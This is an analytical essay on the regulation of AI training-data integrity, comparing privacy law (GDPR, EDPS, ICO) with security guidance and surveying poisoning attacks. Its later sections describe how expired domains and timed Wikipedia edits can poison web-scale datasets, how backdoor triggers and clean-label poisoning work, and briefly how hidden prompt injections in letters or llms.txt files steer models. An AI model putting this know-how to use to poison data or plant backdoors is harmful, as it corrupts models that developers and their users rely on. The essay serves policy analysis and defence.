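# Data integrity and data poisoning in the regulation of AI training data

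## How training data reaches a model and what integrity means

To build an AI model, a developer collects a large body of text, images or records, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit that material. A person who can alter the material can therefore alter the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, starts from the same premise. Data integrity is, roughly, the degree to which people can trust data because they know its origin and nobody has altered it without authorisation. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion, change or removal of training data to change what a model learns. Lawmakers and security agencies have begun to treat integrity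 as a concern of its own, and the tools they have proposed or adopted include tracing and certification, detection, legal duties, incident reporting and liability. To judge any of these tools, one must first know who handles training data.

### From a web page to a model

If a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications, a blog post written years earlier about how banks decide whom to lend to may well have helped shape that model.

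At first, the blogger and anyone else with the site's password control the text, though the company that hosts the site could also change it. Then a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and stores copies of the pages, collects it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has run a crawler since 2007 and gives the results away. Its archive holds over 250 billion pages, according to *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025). In one fortnight of August 2026, it captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). The number of domains only roughly indicates how many parties can write into the archive, because one owner may hold many domains and one domain, such as Wikipedia's, may have many writers. Common Crawl decides which addresses to visit and publishes a registry of publishers who have sent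 it legal requests to opt out, but it does not control the words on a page. Once it has stored a copy, the blogger's later edits do not change that copy, which is now controlled by Common Crawl and the companies that host its files.

Developers often get crawled material from a curator, who selects and cleans it for others to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this in unusual detail for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. The scientific preprints used to train the models came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose curators had taken them from RedPajama, a dataset by the company Together AI. Text can thus pass through two further organisations between its first publication and the developer, and either could add, drop or alter documents. Sherman says that anyone downloading a dataset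 from a university website should find out whether the university made the data, hosts it for somebody else, or lets outsiders upload whatever they like. Some curators, including LAION, distribute a list of web addresses instead of the files themselves, so whoever runs each address on the day of the download controls the content.

The developer then discards much of the material. In *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), removing repeat captures of the same address cut 53.2% of documents. Removing identical documents then cut 14.9% of the rest, so about 40 of every 100 documents survived these two steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline that blocks known malicious domains, keeps only text that a classifier confidently labels English or Chinese, deletes near-duplicates, and uses a model to screen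 for prohibited content. Its developers also fine-tuned Qwen, a model family from another company, Alibaba, to build filters that remove advertisements and navigation bars. The developer mostly controls this stage, but whoever supplies the blocklists and classifiers partly controls it too, since changing one of those changes what gets through without altering any documents.

The developer also decides how much each surviving page counts. Ettinger and colleagues rank web pages by quality within each topic and repeat the best ones. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times, the maximum they allow. If a quality classifier ranks the blogger's page near the top, the model may train on it seven times.

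Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. The Olmo base model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of over 9 trillion, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For the larger version, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including two shorter stages that followed, using more select data. One of those stages, called midtraining, used 24 sources, 11 of which the team labels as existing external data that it filtered or lightly transformed. Several consist of reasoning text generated by other companies' models, so those companies also influence the data. Throughout training, the files sit on the developer's own systems, where an insider or an intruder could change them. The NSA tells organisations to guard against both from the moment they take data in. After training, any effect the page had is already in the weights,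 and editing or deleting the file no longer changes the model.

Fine-tuning is later training on smaller, chosen sets, such as questions paired with good answers. Whoever writes or selects the examples controls this data, and that may be the developer's staff, a contractor or another model. To produce human preference data, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters could change this data, and so could the firm that employs them. Where a developer trains on feedback from ordinary users, every user can contribute a little. The NSA asks organisations to secure such feedback to the same standard as training data, which seems right because both affect the weights.

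The bank probably won't do any of this from scratch, because it can fine-tune a finished model on its own past loans. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights before further training or adaptation, but not if it borrows only the design or code. Derived models are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and traces 146 derivatives to a single base model from IBM. The bank controls its own loan records, although its clerks, its software vendors and the credit bureaus that send it files could change them. It has no control over the data and training that produced the base model. The NSA warns that if bad data compromised the base model, it can also compromise the models built on it.

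The bank also cannot always find out what data a model was trained on. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), many developers release the weights and the code to run them but not the exact data mixture, the filters or the sources they rejected. Olmo 3 and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) are exceptions. The Apertus developers list every training dataset with its version and licence, and also publish the fine-tuning mixture and the preference pairs. A bank that built on either model could look for the blogger's page itself, but with many other models it would have to take the developer's word.

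Sherman complains that policymakers discuss "AI data" as one category when it includes many types of data from many suppliers, and the blogger's page supports his point. He adds that the suppliers' roles overlap. Amazon, for example, hosts other parties' datasets, sells the computing services on which customers train models, and uses training data to build its own products. A rule that places duties on "the supplier" of training data would have to specify which of several firms it covers, and at which step.

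### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that it stays correct and free of unauthorised change, and availability means that the people who need it can get it. A thief who copies the bank's file of applicants breaches confidentiality but may leave every figure unchanged. An employee who is allowed to open the file but secretly changes the figures breaches integrity but not confidentiality. Criminals attack availability when they lock the file and demand a ransom.

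NSA takes its definition of integrity from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In general, integrity is the degree to which data "can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its compliance with an organisation's rules on how data items relate to one another. For example, a rule might require every repayment record to belong to an existing loan. For data being moved, integrity is also the degree to which it "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program).

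ODNI defines provenance as the origin of data and the history of who has held it, lineage as the path it has taken and the alterations along the way, and pedigree as the record of its quality checks and processing steps. NSA tends to combine these concepts, and its "provenance tracking" covers both the origin of data and a log of the path it follows. This wider sense of provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data and every change to it since, is more useful for training data.

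A trustworthy origin and the absence of unexpected change are separate properties, and data can have one without the other. If the bank bought repayment histories from a broker who had made up a tenth of them, the file could arrive exactly as the broker sent it and still not deserve trust. Its cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer derives from a file and that changes if the file changes, would match at both ends. The bank's own ledger has a trustworthy origin, but it would lack integrity if a contractor edited it on the way to the training system.

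Some definitions keep only the second half. A 2007 American standard for industrial control systems, which IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* reproduces, defines integrity as meaning that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authorisation or by accident. It expressly excludes whether the source is trustworthy, so even the data the broker invented would have integrity. This definition may be adequate for a pressure sensor whose maker the operator knows, but it is too narrow for training data, because the blogger's page can arrive exactly as published and still have been written to mislead.

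The word "unexpectedly" is also important. Developers often change training data by deleting duplicates, cutting lines and repeating the better pages, so integrity can only require that somebody authorised each change and can account for it. ODNI does not specify whose expectations count. This matters when data passes through as many hands as described above, because a curator's routine clean-up may surprise the developer who later uses the data.

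### Poisoning, error, bias, drift and prompt injection

A model can go wrong without being attacked, and some attacks don't change the training data. To distinguish these cases, suppose the bank fine-tuned its model on records of past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and employer, and whether the borrower repaid.

Someone at the broker would be poisoning the data if they marked defaulted loans as repaid wherever the borrower worked for a particular company, so that the model would favour that company's staff in future. A clerk who ticks the wrong box or loads the same batch of loans twice makes an honest error. Such errors can also distort the model. NSA notes that unintended duplicates make a model fit its training set too closely and do worse on new cases. Poisoning and honest error differ only in intent, which a file does not show, and they may leave identical rows behind.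 A check on the data might catch both, but somebody would have to investigate the people involved to tell which it had caught.

Statistical bias is systematic distortion, unlike random error, which tends to balance out on average. The bank has repayment records only for applicants it lent to, so the model learns from an unrepresentative group. Even if every row is true, well sourced and untouched, and the data therefore has integrity in both senses, the model's judgements about people unlike past borrowers are still unreliable. A poisoner could also create this kind of skew deliberately, so finding bias does not show how it arose.

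Data drift occurs when the training data was accurate but the world has since changed. The bank trained its model when interest rates were low, but rates have since doubled, and borrowers can no longer manage debts they once could. NSA considers it crucial to tell drift from poisoning. Its rule of thumb is that slow, gradual change in a system's performance points to drift, while abrupt, dramatic change points to an attacker. The rule is a reasonable first guess but a weak test. NSA's own examples of drift include an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, and a similar change in the bank's data, such as from annual to monthly income, would affect performance overnight. An attacker also has good reason to poison the data slowly, since the effect would then look like drift.

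Prompt injection happens when the model is already in use. If the bank's model reads the letters that applicants attach, an applicant can hide a sentence in one of them telling the model to recommend approval. The model may follow it, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it assesses as the same kind of text. The injection does not change the model's weights, so it does not affect the next application, whereas poisoning would have altered the model for every later applicant who fitted the pattern.

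The same text can be both a prompt injection and potential training data. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which website owners post for language models to read, and found prompt injections in a few of them. Such a file is an attempted injection against any model that visits the site. It is also in the July 2026 crawl archive, so it could become training data like any other page. Whether a model would learn anything from it depends on what filtering leaves in and how much text of that kind it takes.

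Finally, privacy law governs personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It sets the conditions under which an organisation may collect, use, share and keep this data, and gives those people rights such as seeing their records and having errors corrected. In the bank's case, it covers the applicants' names, incomes and repayment histories.

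## Why integrity is treated separately from privacy

Someone who steals a blogger's password and rewrites a page about how banks choose borrowers, in order to mislead future models, may invade nobody's privacy, because the page may not describe any identifiable person. A bank may still end up lending to the wrong people as a result. Cases like this are the main reason for treating the integrity of training data separately from privacy. The reasoning is mostly sound, but the officials who warned about poisoning rarely spelled it out, and European privacy law already covers more poisoning than the reasoning suggests.

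### The argument for separation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, and it imposes its duties on whoever decides why and how to use such data. Someone poisoning training data can avoid personal data entirely by working with computer code, product manuals or photographs of road signs. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) says, however, that the volume of data behind today's general-purpose models makes the presence of personal data inevitable unless developers take steps to exclude it. So the GDPR will apply to most web-scale collections, but only to the personal data in them, which would not include a page of false lending advice stored alongside people's names.

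Collecting data lawfully does not make it trustworthy either. The bank might have a proper contract with its broker, a legal basis for using the repayment histories and a schedule for deleting them, and still train on records that the broker invented. A stolen file, on the other hand, can be accurate. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners, as summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), recommends among other steps that buyers require vendors to verify both "the integrity and lawful sourcing" of their data.

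The harm also tends to fall on different people. If a thief copies the bank's file of applicants, the applicants suffer. If the broker marks defaulted loans as repaid, the bank loses money and may pass over better applicants who work for other employers, while the past borrowers in the file lose nothing and may even gain. Past borrowers and rejected applicants can overlap, because someone who borrowed last year may apply again. The bank also processes the rejected applicants' data, which affects how far the GDPR applies.

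Encryption and access controls, the standard protections for private data, do little against poisoned data that is collected in the normal way. Encryption stops people without the key from reading a file, and access controls limit who can open or change it. Neither stops an authorised crawler from copying a poisoned page, and if the developer then encrypts the copy and restricts access to it, these measures protect the poisoned page along with the rest of the data. Sherman argues that, for scraped data, such controls catch changes after collection but cannot detect whether the data was "poisoned from the start". He accepts that they help against later tampering, for example by a contractor who edits the bank's ledger. This part of the argument therefore separates poisoning at the source from ordinary data security, but not poisoning by an insider or an intruder.

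### How explicitly anyone has said so

In April 2023, Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the heads of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The letter, in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023), lists security concerns specific to AI: the origin, quality and accuracy of input data; tampering with training data; and inputs that trick a finished model into making mistakes. Warner called these "distinct from traditional software vulnerabilities" and wrote that some level of regulation was necessary.

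Warner's contrast, though, is with software flaws, not privacy. In the fourth of his sixteen questions to the companies, he asks how they ensure "secure and accurate data inputs" and whether they document their training data for the businesses that build on their models. In the tenth, he asks how they keep personal information private. Asking about these separately implies a distinction, but Warner never argues for one. He also says that the attacks he lists could compromise the confidentiality of training data, which connects the two concerns. In the copies sent to the companies, Warner (2023) supports the discussion of the data supply chain with a guide from the OWASP Foundation, a software security body, that has both AI security and privacy in its title.

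Warner's July 2023 letter to President Biden is even weaker evidence, because it does not mention poisoning, data integrity or privacy. In it, Warner (2023) praises the voluntary commitments that the White House had just obtained from leading AI companies, and recalls that in April he had asked for better documentation of training data. He also complains that the commitments mostly cover the companies' most advanced products, when less capable models can produce the most frequent cases of misuse and compromise because they are more widely adopted. This matters for poisoning because the bank would probably fine-tune a less capable model that somebody else released, which the commitments would not have covered.

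An Australian policy paper, *Poison the well* (Cyber Security CRC, 2023), comes closer to an explicit statement. It says that an organisation must manage confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that integrity is the key one for AI models because they depend on data for training. It notes that poisoning had so far received less attention than phishing and disinformation. It pairs poisoning with threats from the people who label training data, who must be able to change the data to do their job. This applies a traditional security distinction to a new subject. It will persuade readers who already accept the distinction, but the paper's opening does not explain why a privacy law could not protect integrity.

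The joint guidance from NSA and its partners separates integrity from privacy in its structure. A&O Shearman's *US, Australian, New Zealand and UK cybersecurity agencies publish guidance* lists the three areas of risk the guidance identifies, which do not include privacy: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. The list shows what the agencies chose to cover, but it is weak evidence of how they think legislators should divide up the law.

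Sherman's analysis is the most detailed. He divides the data used in AI into seven components, among them training data, testing data and model weights, and asks whether established security practice would protect them. Often it would. For example, a university that stores health records for training can follow an existing control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls for encrypting stored data, keeping it offline and holding the encryption keys in protected hardware. But he finds at least two gaps. The first is poisoning, which calls for filters that screen a dataset's content, and existing measures do not cover such filters well. The second is the neural backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

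An attacker can create a backdoor by tampering with training data, but Sherman also cites research in which the attacker manipulates the model's architecture, the layout that determines how data flows through it. Perfect training data would not prevent the second kind of attack, so he wants developers to test how a network behaves as well as filter what goes into it. He admits that general defences need more research and that some kinds of data, such as video, have received less attention than images.

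These gaps lie between AI and ordinary data security. Sherman treats privacy rules as helpful to integrity, not opposed to it. He recalls that when policymakers in Washington believed the quantity of training data would decide which country led in AI, policy papers and industry lobbyists argued for weak privacy laws so that the United States could beat China. He thinks the kind of basic privacy and security restrictions they opposed would help protect model weights from theft.

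Sherman also warns against overstating what is new. He finds that many risks to AI data are risks to data in general, and that existing practice could reduce them if organisations followed it. A company does not need an AI law to know that it should not leave training data on a public server without a password. If Sherman is right, a separate regime for integrity should be narrow, covering only content that was already bad when it arrived and hidden behaviour in models. The rules that now cover locks and passwords should continue to do so. Otherwise, a company would have two sets of duties and two regulators for the same server.

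### How far the GDPR already reaches

The best argument against separating integrity from privacy is that European data protection law has always covered more than secrecy. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental damage, under a principle called "integrity and confidentiality". Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk to people's rights, and expressly mentions the integrity of processing systems as well as their confidentiality.

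The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, under a regulation worded much like the GDPR. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) covers poisoning under the principle of security. The EDPS says that a personal data breach may result if somebody compromises the confidentiality or integrity of training data. The legal definition of such a breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data, so a contractor who changes repayment records could cause one without leaking any data.

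King and Saade go further and list poisoning among the threats to privacy, because poisoning even a small part of a training set can make it easier to extract personal information from the finished model. A poisoning attack can therefore also be a privacy attack, but it doesn't have to be, since an attacker who wants the bank to approve bad loans doesn't need to extract personal information.

If the broker alters the records of real borrowers, marking their defaults as repayments, the GDPR's duty of accuracy clearly applies, because the records describe identifiable people and are now false. The duty of security also applies if somebody accessed the data without authorisation. But enforcement is weak in this case, because it relies partly on people asking to see their records and complaining about mistakes, and few borrowers will complain about a record that makes their credit history look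 better than it is.

If the broker instead makes up borrowers, the records look just like personal data but relate to no living person. Nobody has a right to correct them, and it is hard to see how they could be personal data. A person has a claim only if the broker attaches an invented history to their real name. Yet both kinds of invention may harm the model equally, since the bank would normally remove the names before training.

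Suppose next that the poison is the blogger's page, which contains no personal data, and that the bank uses the resulting model to assess applicants. The GDPR governs the assessments, because they concern identifiable people, but not the page. EDPS warns that an institution that fails to check how well its model performs risks breaching the duty of accuracy if the model then produces inaccurate personal data. Article 32 also covers the integrity of processing systems, so a bank arguably must protect its scoring model from poison even when the poison contains no personal data. This reading is reasonable, and it extends the GDPR well beyond the contents of the training set.

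It has two drawbacks, however. First, the duty would fall on the bank, which came last in the chain and may be unable to find out what the base model learned from. The curator who passed on the poisoned page would have no duty under the GDPR for that page. EDPS partly addresses this by advising buyers to ask suppliers how they ensured the integrity of a model during development, but a supplier can decline to answer. Second, a credit score is a prediction, and EDPS explains accuracy as requiring that personal data not be incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. If a poisoned model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, her failure to repay does not by itself make the figure false.

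Other cases involve no personal data in either training or use. The bank's engineers might use a model to help write software, and an attacker might have poisoned its training data so that it recommends insecure code. The GDPR does not apply until the software mishandles somebody's personal data. The argument for a separate duty is very strong here, and Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act impose one for high-risk systems by requiring data quality and security whether or not the data are personal. The gap in the GDPR's coverage could also widen. King and Saade report an unsettled proposal to weaken its definition of personal data, and any narrowing would remove some training data from its accuracy and security duties.

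### What data protection regulators ask for

The EDPS's advice on security shows that a privacy regulator can recognise poisoning and still offer little protection against it. The advice clearly distinguishes two kinds of harm. A loss of integrity, through poisoning for example, may make the system malfunction or give wrong results, while a loss of confidentiality affects the individuals whose data has leaked. Yet none of the five measures it suggests for this risk involves checking whether the training data can be trusted. Two are mainly about confidentiality, namely removing or disguising identities and training on artificial data so that no real records can leak. Encryption protects stored files, and secure coding and stronger log-ins keep intruders out of the system.

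The reason is probably that EDPS wrote the guidance as a data protection authority and explicitly set aside its separate role under the AI Act. It also says that its lists are not exhaustive. Its wording reflects this limited mandate. EDPS writes "training personal data" throughout, and even defines data poisoning as the manipulation of a "training personal dataset". Read literally, that definition could not cover the blogger's page.

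EDPS's discussion of accuracy is more useful, partly because it separates two meanings of the word. In law, accuracy means that personal data is correct. Statistical accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. Either can be present without the other, and a backdoor exploits the difference. If one loan application in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the model gets every one of those wrong, its statistical accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. If the bank's test set contains no triggers, the measured figure does not fall at all. EDPS recommends testing models on unusual cases and on inputs designed to fool them. This is good advice, but a tester would need luck to find a trigger that an attacker had chosen to be rare.

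EDPS asks for training data that is clean, well prepared and representative. It also repeats an earlier warning that web scraping may breach the principle of accuracy if nobody has assessed the reliability of the sources. This warning is the closest it comes to an integrity check on content. A developer who followed it would have to ask who runs each website and whether they can be believed, and someone looking for poisoned data would want to know the same things. But the warning applies only to scraping for personal data, and assessing a source once would not reveal that someone took over the site later.

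The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a similar emphasis. *Information security and integrity*, part of the ICO's material for auditing AI systems, describes controls that include measures to prevent privacy attacks on models and rewards for researchers who find vulnerabilities or possible breaches of personal data. The ICO also tells organisations to work out how an attacker could compromise a system, which would have to include poisoning if done thoroughly. Neither regulator argues that integrity needs its own law, but their guidance indirectly supports one by showing how much a regulator leaves out when its powers are limited to personal data.

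### Where the two aims conflict

Integrity and privacy are also kept apart because protecting one can damage the other. Investigators need old records to find out how poisoned data got into a model, but privacy law generally requires organisations to keep fewer of them.

Integrity and privacy conflict most sharply over deletion. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the joint guidance calls for developers to store training data in append-only databases with cryptographic signatures, and to make every modification traceable. An append-only database never removes old entries. Suppose a past borrower asks the bank to erase her repayment history, as the GDPR often entitles her to do. The bank may break the law if it refuses, but if it complies, it can no longer show what the model was trained on.

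Deletion may also help her less than she hopes. King and Saade report that retraining without the data is the only certain way to remove it from a model. Techniques for making a model forget selected material have serious limitations. Erasing the file therefore removes the evidence without undoing the file's effect on the model. An attacker could exploit this by contributing poisoned records under his own name, waiting for training to finish, and exercising his right to have them erased.

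The bank could try to satisfy both demands by deleting the record and keeping only its cryptographic hash in the log. The hash would show that a particular record had once existed, and anyone with a copy could confirm the match. But a hash of something short, such as a date of birth, is easy to reverse by guessing, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and an ordinary computer can hash them all almost instantly. A hash of the whole record is harder to reverse, but it might still count as personal data if the bank could connect it to the borrower. The bank could instead encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The log would stay intact, but nobody could read the entry to check whether it was poisoned.

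Legislators could settle much of the conflict more directly by requiring provenance logs and specifying what they must contain and how long they must be kept. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure where EU or national law requires it to keep the data. Writing such a law would also force legislators to decide openly how much of people's privacy to give up for traceability. A voluntary recommendation from security agencies doesn't create a legal requirement, so a developer who follows it takes on the legal risk alone.

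Minimisation, the rule that organisations should hold only the personal data they need, creates a milder conflict. EDPS suggests training on a representative sample, replacing street addresses with postcodes and exact incomes with broad bands, and adding random noise to the data, an approach related to differential privacy. These steps make individuals harder to identify, but they also make fabrication harder to detect. If the broker had carelessly given 400 invented borrowers an income of exactly £31,417, an analyst would notice at once. After the bank had replaced incomes with bands, those borrowers would look like everyone else between £30,000 and £40,000. A careful bank would therefore check the records before making these changes.

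Minimisation can help integrity too. A bank that decides it doesn't need social media posts to predict repayment also prevents anyone from poisoning its model through them. To protect privacy, King and Saade call for developers to disclose the sources of all their training data, which would also help anyone trying to trace poisoned data. And privacy measures sometimes require keeping records. King and Saade point out that a developer must keep a particular phone number on a block list to stop a model from revealing it.

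Federated learning, in which the training data stays on separate devices or servers, poses a harder problem. Five banks, for example, could each train a copy of a shared model on their own loans and send only the changes in its weights to a coordinator, who combines them. Neither the coordinator nor the other banks would see a bank's customer data. King and Saade recommend federated learning as one of several ways to build privacy into a system, but caution that attackers may still extract information from models trained this way.

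The arrangement makes poisoning harder to detect because the coordinator cannot see the records most worth inspecting. If a clerk at one of the banks has falsified its loan histories, the coordinator receives only numbers that already reflect the false data. The coordinator can compare the five contributions and question any that stands out, but a bank that lends mainly to farmers may stand out for honest reasons, and a patient attacker could avoid standing out by keeping each change small. The coordinator could also ask every bank to check and vouch for its own records, but the integrity of the shared model would then depend on the least careful of the five.

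## How poisoned material enters training data

An attacker's options depend on which part of a model's production they can reach. NIST's AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data), classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim and access. These differences matter for regulation because a check that catches one kind of attack may miss another.

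### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it can make the model too unreliable to use. Someone who swapped defaults and repayments in a large share of the bank's loan records would make its model worse for almost every applicant. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages too. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal damage on this scale.

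A targeted attack changes the model's answers only in cases the attacker has chosen. The target might be one applicant or a group, such as the employees of the company the dishonest broker wanted to favour. If the group is small, the model's overall accuracy barely falls, as with a rare trigger. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against, and cites a mathematical result showing that there is a limit to what any defence can achieve when the target is a group.

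In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to poison the data first and later get the trigger into an input. For the bank's model, that might mean an applicant who includes a particular phrase in a letter. With a public chatbot, anyone can simply type the trigger. NIST cites research in which a single trigger word made the model give answers it would otherwise have refused to give.

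### What the attacker can reach

An attacker may control the training data, its labels, the training code or the model itself. In supervised learning, each training example has a label that gives the right answer. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Malware detection is a realistic case, because anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspicious software, but anti-virus programs label it.

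Training data can be poisoned even when every label is correct. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a particular cat for a dog could slightly alter photographs of dogs. People would still see dogs, but the model would pick up features that the photographs now share with the cat. Clean-label backdoors, which use correctly labelled examples, typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but a reviewer who checked every label would find no mistakes. Data can also be poisoned without falsifying any records. For example, a data broker could make a lending model favour one company's employees by leaving out those who had defaulted.

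The distinction largely disappears when a language model pretrains on text. The label is always the next token in the text, so whoever writes the page controls both the example and its label.

Attackers also differ in what they know. To test a system against the worst case, some researchers assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the data, the model's design and its training settings. The success rates of their published attacks are therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve. In much of the older research, they also assumed that the attacker could change the training data.

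### Expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could poison web-scale training data. Their first method, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of web addresses, such as LAION's. A developer who downloads an image a year after the list was compiled may not get the image the compiler saw. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can take it over and serve any image at the old address. The attacker cannot change the caption, which is stored in the list.

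At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images, for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000, and the last column below gives these amounts as minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
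|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable the day it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year. The figures are approximate, and elsewhere in the paper Carlini and colleagues give a slightly different range for the $1,000 budget, 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets.

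To see whether anybody still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model put the target image in the attacker's chosen class in six of the ten cases. In a similar test, nine out of ten harmless images set off a filter for sexual content.

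They also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, although they could inspect only a sample of its altered domains.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second method, frontrunning, suits websites that anyone can edit but where moderators soon undo bad edits. Developers who want Wikipedia's text generally use the official snapshots it publishes on a schedule. If an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot reaches it, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer corrects the live page an hour later.

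Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They based the estimate on public records of past edits and snapshots, without making any edits themselves. They found that they could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would reach an article, and that roughly a third of corrections took more than an hour. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. This is a particular worry for smaller languages, because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

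### How the figures travelled, and what has changed

The NSA and its partners repeat this study's main numbers but leave out most of the qualifications. They report that enough control for "effective poisoning" costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. They don't mention that $60 buys control of only 0.01% of the images, or that the attack's effectiveness depends on how much poisoned data is needed to affect a model.

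They also write that an analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues gave this figure as an estimate "absent any other defensive measures", and expected editing limits and IP address bans to keep a real attacker well below it. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, so a persistent attacker might do better against a few chosen pages. That is probably the more realistic threat, since someone who wants to mislead the bank's model about lending needs to alter only articles related to lending.

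Six of the ten datasets now include cryptographic hashes of their images, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed. One is LAION-2B, which the NSA still cited as an example of a vulnerable dataset in 2025. The program that made about three-quarters of the download requests can now check these hashes, but the check is optional and also rejects images that a website has only resized. COYO-700M does not include hashes, and neither did three datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first circulated their findings.

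It is less clear whether Wikipedia has changed its snapshots. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change. In 2025, the NSA said the snapshots were still taken at known times, though it may have relied on the 2023 paper.

The paper's reviewers objected that the expired-domain attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Both points seem right. The attack revealed no deep flaw in machine learning. This is good news for a regulator, because a remedy is already known and the obstacle is getting people to use it.

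### Pages that nobody can compare

An attacker can poison an open web crawl by publishing a page and waiting for a crawler to collect it, without needing an expired domain or a known collection schedule. The NSA points out that such crawls have no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare a page with. A hash of the crawler's copy would not expose a page that was already misleading when it was collected.

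Publishing a new page is easier than buying a listed domain, but the result is less certain. The buyer knows which future downloads will include their image, while the writer of a new page cannot know whether the page will survive a developer's filters.

For crawled data, the NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop a lone blogger but would do much less against someone who owned many websites and posted the same material on all of them.

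### Contractors, insiders and borrowed models

Other attackers already help produce the training data. NIST notes that the example answers used in fine-tuning and the human preference data used afterward may both come from large numbers of people. A contractor who supplied 200 bad comparisons out of 20,000 would control 1% of the set, while 200 pages would be about one in 11 million of those in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. The larger share may not make the attack easier, since that depends on how much poisoned data a model needs, but the contractor at least knows that the developer intends to use the work.

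Access controls help only partly, because the developer has to let contractors write their own files. An employee with access to the stored data can alter a file after it has passed every check on arrival.

The bank could also start from a model that somebody else has compromised. NIST classes this as model poisoning, and cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training. Inspecting the base model's training data might not reveal the problem. NIST also describes an attack that a rule covering only datasets would miss, in which a supplier lowers the model's accuracy on selected classes by manipulating only the random choices that the training program makes.

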